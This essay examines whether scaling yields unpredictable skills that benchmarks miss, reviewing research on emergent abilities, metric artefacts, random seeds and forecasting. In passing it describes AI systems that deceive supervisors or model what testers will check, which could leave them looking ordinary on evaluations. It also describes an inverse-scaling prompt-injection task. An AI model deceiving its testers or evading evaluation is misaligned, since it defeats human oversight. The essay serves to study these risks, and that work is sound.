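# Whether capability gains from scale are unpredictable in direction, and what metrics of intended skills miss

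## The argument, premise by premise, and the terms it needs

Large AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, improve with scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The improvement is broad but uneven. Scaling makes a system better at skills its developers wanted, such as coding or mathematics, and can also improve skills nobody asked for. This matters for safety because developers, governments and the public judge how advanced a system is largely by its scores on a fairly small set of tests. If a system can gain dangerous skills that those tests do not cover, its scores are a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

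A hypothetical company trains a new model and runs the usual tests. The model does about as well as its competitors on coding problems and professional exams. It is also far better than any earlier model at making plans that unfold over weeks and at working out what its testers believe and will check next, but the company did not test those skills. The scores are correct, but anyone who uses them to judge how powerful the model is will class it as ordinary, and the company will probably give it the safeguards it gives to ordinary models.

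The argument that such a case could arise has five premises:

1. Scale adds skills beyond those that developers target.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which skills a larger system will gain, or how much of each.
3. Some of those skills could be reasoning that makes a system dangerous, such as long-range planning or modelling other people's beliefs.
4. Current metrics mostly sample intended skills, meaning the skills that developers train for or track as goals.
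5. Scores on intended skills do not reliably stand in for the others.

The conclusion is that a system could be dangerous while its tracked scores look unremarkable.

Premises 1 and 3 make the model in the example possible. Premise 2 explains why the company cannot write the missing test beforehand, since it would have to know what to test for. Premises 4 and 5 concern the measurements, and a critic needs to refute only one of them. The argument fails if companies test directly for planning and for modelling testers, or if coding scores are a good enough proxy for those abilities that direct tests are unnecessary. The likelihood of the bad outcome depends heavily on premise 5, because a proxy can be good, middling or useless.

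### Training, loss and scaling laws

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they give it an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The loss is the model's average error. The error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

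A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives the loss from model size, data or computing power. In its simplest form, for computing power C, it is a power law:

L(C) = a · C^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b · log C, a straight line, which researchers extend to estimate the loss of a larger run before training it. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that such lines fit with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude, as long as developers increase model size, data and training together. The loss has a floor above zero, because what comes next in a text is partly random.

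The law forecasts an average, though, and an average can move smoothly while its parts do not. The loss is a weighted sum over all the kinds of text in the data:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where each w is the share of one kind of text and each L is the model's loss on it. Suppose that the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million. A model could go from hopeless to perfect at them and the total loss would shift by a few millionths, which nobody would notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues explain it in the same way: a specific task is a tiny slice of everything a model can output, much as one day's weather varies more than the average for the season. This is the main theoretical reason to take premise 2 seriously. A very precise forecast of the loss is compatible with many different distributions of gains across particular skills.

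After pretraining, many developers add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks whose success a program can check, such as writing code that passes a software test, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers choose the tasks, so this stage has clear targets, but the reward depends only on the result. A model that learns to break a long programming job into stages has also practised planning, whether or not anyone intended that. Training in an environment built for one skill can therefore also develop an untargeted skill, meaning one that developers did not target through any training objective, chosen dataset or training environment.

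### Benchmarks, capability and propensity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%. People build a benchmark only after deciding that a skill is worth measuring, and they tend to choose skills they want to sell or study. This is the ordinary explanation of premise 4. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system could do, or help someone do, a specified serious harm. These partly fill the gap in measurement, but only for the harms they specify.

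A system's capability is what it can do when well prompted, equipped and motivated, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Ganguli and colleagues measured how often models got sums right, which is evidence of capability. They also found that the toxicity of the models' text rose smoothly with model size, which is closer to a propensity. The five premises concern capability. A model may be able to plan for weeks and deceive its testers without any tendency to do so, and capability tests would not reveal whether it has that tendency. The capability still matters, because a person could direct it at a harmful goal, or the tendency could appear later.

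### Three things that "unpredictable" can mean

People who call AI progress unpredictable may mean that they cannot tell when a skill will arrive, how large the gain will be, or which skill it will be. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

The most familiar kind of unpredictability is in when a skill will appear. Ganguli and colleagues note that versions of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. A researcher who had only the small models would have known what to test but had little idea at what size the skill would appear. This is the standard picture of an emergent ability, which is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating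 from the smaller ones. Researchers dispute how many such jumps are real and how many come from the way the test counts correct answers.

The size of the gain can surprise people even when they expect some gain. Google's program-writing models improved very little as they grew about a hundredfold. Then one further doubling, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

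It is harder to predict which skill will appear, because nobody may have written a test for it. Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that they thought language models should not be used for, and normally are not. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. It also showed a similar racial bias. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

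Accuracy in this experiment rose with model size, and the racial disparity rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. A researcher who had tested mid-sized models could probably have guessed the result for the large one, so the difficulty lay in thinking of the test. The experiment is good evidence that models have skills nobody has checked for. It is much weaker evidence about danger, since 63% accuracy is poor and predicting reoffending from a short description takes no planning or deceit.

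The worry that gains from scale are unpredictable in direction is about which skill appears, but much of the evidence people cite for it, including the addition curve, is about when a skill appears.

### Who made the argument, and which parts of it

The earliest of the main texts, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), criticizes a different metric. Some forecasters at the time used growth in world GDP to define when AI would count as transformative and how fast the change would be. Kokotajlo objected that the skills that let AI push humanity past a point of no return may differ from those that speed up the economy, and may come years earlier. If the strategically important skills arrive together, he reasoned, AI moves quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth figures give no useful warning. If they arrive separately,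 the economically useful skills may come before or after the dangerous ones.

Kokotajlo makes the same argument as premise 5, but about GDP instead of benchmark scores, and only part of it applies to benchmarks. Several of his reasons concern delay and cost. New factories take years to build, and a system that costs a million dollars a day might guide a political faction long before it was cheap enough to replace workers. Benchmarks have no such lag, since a company can run them on the day training ends. His point about skills does apply, because one of his scenarios has a human-level AI that is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, which is close to the hypothetical model with average coding scores. He called his arguments inconclusive, and later reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose growth-based definition he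 was criticising, still expected growth to speed up first.

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed an early, clear statement of Premise 1 in written dialogues that began in September 2021. Ngo is an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued by analogy that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because training finds very similar patterns for both. He thought that proving theorems and manipulating people also have more in common than they appear to. Ngo was doubtful. He expected that a system would be unlikely to develop self-modelling unless training pushed hard for it, and he thought a system might reason powerfully for hours yet lose coherence over a week if nobody had trained it in long-term memory. Yudkowsky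 answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising.

The car comparison brings premises 1 and 5 into conflict. If a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, then a test on red cars is a good test for blue cars too, so the case for premise 1 is also a case against premise 5. The same dialogue suggests how both premises could hold. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove a hard theorem by memorising many shallow patterns and searching widely, without abstracting mathematics as deeply as people do. Two systems could then earn the same mathematics score in different ways, and perhaps only one of them would have the general problem-solving ability that carries over to manipulating people.

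In their second dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed premise 2. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2014 he had not foreseen that AI would master the board game Go in 2016. He said that even in such a well-understood domain, it is hard to work out "which problems will fall to which level of cognitive capacity". But researchers were already aiming at Go, so his example is better evidence that the timing of capability gains is unpredictable than that their direction is. He also expected GDP to stay on its old trend until catastrophe, which is a stronger form of Kokotajlo's version of premise 5.

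Ganguli and colleagues assert premises 1 and 2, and they come nearest to premise 4, because their thesis includes the existence of important unmeasured tasks. They are more cautious about premise 3, writing that harmful skills may emerge at scale and be hard to anticipate, but their examples are biased predictions and toxic text. They also report that lower loss goes with better average performance across many tasks, which critics of premise 5 could cite.

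The term "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares of MIRI, whose 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem* predicts that some system will generalise far beyond its training and master physics, bioengineering and psychology, "probably without needing explicit training for its most skilled feats". He compares this to human evolution, which never selected anyone for rocket engineering but still led to a moon landing. The essay asserts premises 1 and 3 but does little to support premise 5. Soares expects the skills to arrive in one leap because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think, and a system that had mastered physics would score above average on a physics exam. Established metrics also show the change in his own analogy, since people with machines far outdo other animals on airspeed and altitude. He warns that scores on alignment tests will improve and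 create a false sense of security, but those tests concern propensity. Soares also says that he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it, so the essay is better evidence of what the worry is than of whether it is right.

Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt warned in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that emergence can quickly make AI systems look different. His series *More Is Different for AI* argues from past systems that scale has already brought qualitative changes and will bring more. Both texts support premise 1. His 2023 essay *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* adds that if a capability would help a model reach a lower training loss, it will probably emerge, even if current models show little of it. As examples of premise 3, he singles out deception, meaning fooling human supervisors instead of doing the intended task, and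 optimization, meaning choosing among diverse actions by their long-term consequences.

Steinhardt's rule also counts against the strongest reading of premise 2. If researchers can ask which skills would lower the loss, they can list candidates and test for them, so the direction of capability gains would be partly foreseeable. The list would be long, since almost anything people do when they write could help predict their text, and the rule doesn't specify when a skill would appear or how large the gain would be.

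None of these early texts contains the whole argument about benchmarks, because none defends premise 5 for test scores. A more recent argument offered for it is that AI has nothing like an IQ, a single quantity that would let an observer infer one skill from another. The main evidence is the order in which skills arrived. Computers mastered chess long before they could write a decent paragraph, and language models that wrote fluent essays still failed to count the letters in a word. Researchers now call this unevenness, measured against the human pattern, jaggedness. But a surprising order is not enough to show that AI lacks such a quantity, because skills can arrive in an odd sequence and still improve together from one model to the next.

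The main reply to the argument is that general ability may lift all skills together, so a system with ordinary coding scores would also have ordinary planning skills. If a general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension behind most differences in models' scores, also covers dangerous skills, premise 5 fails. But the more closely skills improve together, the less likely anyone is to see one dangerous skill on its own, in a system too weak to do much with it, before the rest arrive. Kokotajlo's fork already contained this problem.

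## Whether sudden gains are real or produced by the metric

Emergent abilities are the evidence people cite most often for premise 2. The dispute is over whether the sudden rise in scores reflects a sudden gain in skill or results from the scoring rule. If the scoring rule produces it, a better rule would have shown the skill growing in smaller models, and developers would have had some warning.

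### The published jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In practice, lacking an ability means scoring no better than random guessing. They measured scale mainly by training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

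One of their examples is three-digit arithmetic, where GPT-3 first had some success at 13 billion parameters, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training. Google's LaMDA models first managed the task at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the compute. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's later PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, scored above chance. The second example is better evidence for premise 2, because experts saw no improvement with scale and suspected a design flaw, when more scale was enough.

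The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. At first, training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only those with 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to when a skill will appear, even one already seen in another model.

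### How scoring can make a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many published jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, so the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

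| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average tokens right out of 10 | Exact match (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens to the average answer, but exact match rises only from about zero to 0.11. Two more correct tokens raise it to 0.90. A plot of the last column would show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, although the model improved steadily throughout.

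The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the exact-match rate over K tokens is exp(−K × loss). With K = 10, cutting the loss from 0.22 to 0.11 and then to 0.05 raises exact match from 0.11 to about 0.33 and then to about 0.61. A smooth power law for the loss can therefore produce what looks like a sudden gain in exact match.

Small test sets make the effect stronger. At p = 0.5, a model would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. The graph would then show no ability even though the model had a little.

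Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, so they checked whether the formula matched actual models. They had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped when the answer was four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly instead. When they returned to exact match with more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

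They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Of the claimed emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and zero otherwise. Multiple-choice grade can also hide progress, since the probability of the right option may rise for a long time before it overtakes the others. The 92% figure is suggestive, but if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. They ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade showed none under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

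Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt gains in image models, so they set out to create some by changing the metric. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that classified handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right. These experiments show that a metric can produce a sudden gain, but not that one did so in any particular case in a language model.

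Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no "evidence to suggest that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious and leaves open the possibility that language models have emergent abilities. Errors also compound less when answers are short. If GPT-3 got each digit of a three-digit answer right or wrong independently, its rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit sums would mean that its accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%, which is still a large gain.

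Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### When only the finished task counts

A smooth metric is not necessarily the right one. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei defends the original reports by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

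The reply is stronger for many kinds of harm. A program meant to break into a computer network may need ten steps to work in sequence, and nine correct steps may leave the network untouched. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about one time in nine. At 99% per step, it succeeds nine times in ten. Victims are affected by the success rate of the whole attack, shown in the right-hand column of the table, so the change is still abrupt for them even if a critic who calls it a mirage has explained its shape.

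But the right metric depends on how the harm would happen, and exact match on a single attempt can also understate the danger. An attacker who can retry freely, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would have about a 90% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts at p = 0.8. The model would therefore be dangerous in that attacker's hands well before its single-attempt score was high. A half-finished attack can also do damage, and a model that can detect and correct its own mistakes would succeed more often than the simple formula predicts.

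Developers can also keep both measures. Completed tasks show what a model can do now, and accuracy on each step may show what models will be able to do later. Partial credit, however, requires an answer key. Anyone can see which digit of a sum is wrong, but to grade a month-long plan to deceive an organisation, a tester has to decide what counts as a correct step, and there may be many good plans with few steps in common.

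### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or one-step predictions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* offers some of the best evidence for this view. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on 12 tests, even when one was much larger and the other had trained on more text.

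On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K, and its Chinese translation. Du and colleagues write the pattern as:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

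Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as the loss falls. Since the loss depends on model size, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size for models trained on the same amount of data. On this account, we can't predict from the flat part of the curve where it will end. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so the curve bends but doesn't jump.

To test the mirage explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, which could look like the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found, but Du and colleagues point out that this score can improve without the model learning anything about the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, where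 lower is better. A model that puts high probability on a random option does worse on average, so it can improve to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly. The models beat 0.75 only once their loss fell below the threshold. The same problem could affect the LaMDA result, where a smoother Brier score need not mean that the smaller models knew more.

The continuous metrics covered only the two exams, so exact-match scoring might still produce the threshold on the word problems. The threshold of 2.2 applies to one corpus and one tokenizer, so developers with different data cannot assume it holds for their models. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models are not guaranteed to have new thresholds.

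Some thresholds may come from a network's structure. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that the number of layers (successive processing stages) a network needs might grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps in a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. This is a counterexample to the claim that the metric produces every threshold, but it does not show that the thresholds on exams or arithmetic have the same cause.

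### The part that luck plays

Most scaling graphs show one trained model at each size, because large training runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model many times to see how the graphs would change. They varied only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, they trained small transformers on sums of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that generalised well to the longer sums and one that did badly. The share of models scoring above 20%, which they counted as successful, rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trained a single model at each size would often have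 seen that jump, though other seeds produced a nearly straight line on the same task.

Suppose a model's chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If a developer trains one model at each size, there is about a 34% chance that the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). The graph would seem to show that a model must reach the third size to learn the skill, even though the chance rises with each size and a smaller model could have learned it.

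A model must still reach a minimum size to learn a skill. In the addition experiment, no one-layer model handled the longer sums, however wide it was, though such models were perfect on sums of the trained lengths. Success became possible at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer (the parts of a transformer that choose which earlier tokens to use), and the two groups appeared abruptly at that point. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept that there is a real threshold for when a skill becomes learnable, but place it well below the size at which a typical graph would show it.

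They checked whether exact match was creating the two groups by replacing it with a continuous metric, and the groups remained. The metric was the model's highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over the test.

Repeating this with a full-sized language model would have cost too much, so the researchers took two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, reset the last attention layer and the output layer at random, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 25% or better. The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, and a statistical test found that a split this clear would have a probability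 below 0.001 if there were only one group.

The low group scored below chance because its models had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so part of the ability that emerged was following a format. Format probably doesn't fully explain the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, since their models improved smoothly on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They suspected that MMLU questions are harder.

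In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The added capacity made the models more systematic, but which rule they learned still depended on chance.

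In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a cause of sudden gains. They used Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training.

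The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, several attention heads switched from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to a few useful ones. One head learned to attend to the previous token, and another learned to find the token to copy.

The researchers tested whether these changes caused the skill by taking the model from just before the jump and making selected heads use the attention patterns from just after it. Transferring the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could already do much of the remaining work, and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right parts of the input. Similar experiments on three other tasks, including identifying which of two named people receives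 something in a sentence, gave the same general result.

They then trained small models on artificial puzzles for which they knew the ideal attention pattern. In one, each cell of a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule was equally simple at every row length, but models took longer to learn it as the rows grew, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct cells, the models began learning almost at once. This suggests that a skill can look absent for so long because a model benefits little from being able to process the relevant tokens until it finds them.

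The largest Pythia model in the study has less than 1% of the parameters of the 2020 version of GPT-3, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models or more sophisticated skills. They also tracked individual examples, and the jump came at different times for different examples of the same task, so a score averaged over many examples would rise more smoothly than their graphs. Planning a deception is very different from copying a number, and it could draw on many such component skills and so arrive gradually.

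The Qwen experiment is also in some tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well. Across its 80 seeds, the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, but MMLU performance split into groups, so one could not tell from the overall loss which models had the skill. Du and colleagues trained their models from scratch, some of them far larger, and might not have noticed rare failures because they did not repeat each run with many seeds. The safest reading is that loss predicts typical performance well, and that chance matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn.

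### What follows for timing and for direction

Critics of emergence are right that a flat score is weak evidence of no progress. Researchers who have an answer key, a continuous metric and enough test questions can often see improvement before a model can complete a task. For some skills, though, they will see no improvement until the model reaches a threshold. If Zhao and colleagues' results carry over to large models, the best possible forecast for a skill near its threshold would be a probability, because a company could train two models of the same size and find the skill in only one.

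None of these findings shows which skill to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues could show that addition improves smoothly because BIG-Bench already contained addition, and Du and colleagues could find thresholds only on the 12 tests they ran. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage argument does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement. Even if that argument is entirely correct, it does not refute premise 2 as a claim about direction. Wei and colleagues noted that developers had not explicitly included these tasks in pretraining, and that people probably did not know everything the models could already do.

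The studies give a few clues about which skills will improve next. Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks on which every current model scores at chance may be the next to improve. The puzzle experiments imply that skills that depend on finding a few relevant details in a long text will tend to appear late. In Du and colleagues' study, the four tests with a threshold all began to improve at the same loss, so progress on one would have been a reason to check the others.

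Random seeds could make direction harder to predict. If each of ten skills had a 50% chance of appearing at some model size, independently of the others, two training runs with the same design and data could each end with any of 1,024 combinations of skills. How much seeds affect predictability depends heavily on whether the skills are independent. The experiments on seeds leave this open because Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a model that gained one skill was more likely to gain the others.

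## How well a particular skill can be forecast before training

Before a large training run, a developer can try to forecast the new model's average loss, its average score over many benchmarks, or its score on a single skill. The loss is the easiest to forecast because it averages over so many tokens. Averaging over benchmarks helps in the same way. If a forecaster is typically off by 10 points on each of 25 benchmarks, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be off by only 2 points. A very accurate forecast of the average may therefore be little help in predicting the score on any one benchmark.

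Premise 2 concerns single skills, which are the hardest of the three to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites a claim by Gadre and colleagues that individual tasks can be hard to predict, while an average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

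### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in forecasting, a very close prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. OpenAI based the prediction on a scaling law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at the run's partial results.

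OpenAI then tried to forecast a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask for short Python functions, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For groups of problems, OpenAI found roughly this pattern:

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%. OpenAI fitted the constants to models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and split the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot. It was almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

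A thousandfold gap is large, and registering the prediction in advance makes the result more convincing, but OpenAI chose favourable conditions. Because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm, OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given enough attempts. That excludes the problems on which a new ability would first show up. Each forecast was also an average over a group of problems, and OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

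OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was the Hindsight Neglect task, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Trends that change direction

Hindsight Neglect came from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so entrants could not tailor a task to their quirks.

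The Hindsight Neglect task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and the player happens to win. It was still a bad bet, because it loses $85 on average. But the prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model can therefore match every example by checking only whether the player won, and that rule gives the wrong answer to the final question.

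A plausible explanation of the reversal is that a weak model learns little from the examples and guesses, a stronger one picks up the easy rule and does worse than guessing, and an even stronger one works out the odds. *Inverse Scaling* gives a similar explanation for several other winning tasks, in which a model can mistake an easy task for the harder one it is meant to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that larger models may choose a wrong answer more consistently because they are more confident in it.

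Other trends have also reversed. As Google's PaLM models grew, they got worse and then better on several of the prize-winning tasks. On one called Prompt Injection, models got better and then worse. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected larger ones to keep improving. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

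The contest does not show how common this is, because entrants were looking for failures. No entry met the judges' criteria for the larger prizes. Some of the tasks also measure habits more than capabilities. In one, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, while larger ones more often correct it, as GPT-4 did in a published example. A model that can correct a misspelled word can almost certainly copy one, so larger models' lower scores are weak evidence of what they can do.

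In Hindsight Neglect, the score may even have fallen while a skill was growing, because a model has to be fairly good at learning from examples before bad examples can mislead it. A company that saw only the score would conclude that its models were getting worse at reasoning about bets, shortly before they became good at it.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Reversals are an extreme case. Ordinary multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast, and in their 2024 paper Schaeffer and colleagues worked out one reason. They took five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, and ran them on twelve well-known benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result rose with its training compute. They repeated this at each step of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

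1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct option.
2. Convert it back into an ordinary probability, measured against everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Score 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the first quantity's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions (1 would be a perfect correlation). Step 2 keeps the models in the same order, so a correlation based on rank stays the same. At step 3, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%, and it fell further at step 4. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

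The damage begins at step 3 because that is where the wrong options enter the calculation. An invented example shows how a larger model can learn more about the right answer and still get the question wrong:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of wrong option A | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability of wrong option B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
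| Probability of wrong option C | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option five times the probability that the smaller model does, but it gives option A twenty times as much. A forecaster who predicted the first row perfectly would still get the result wrong. Predicting accuracy also requires predicting how much probability the model will give each tempting wrong option.

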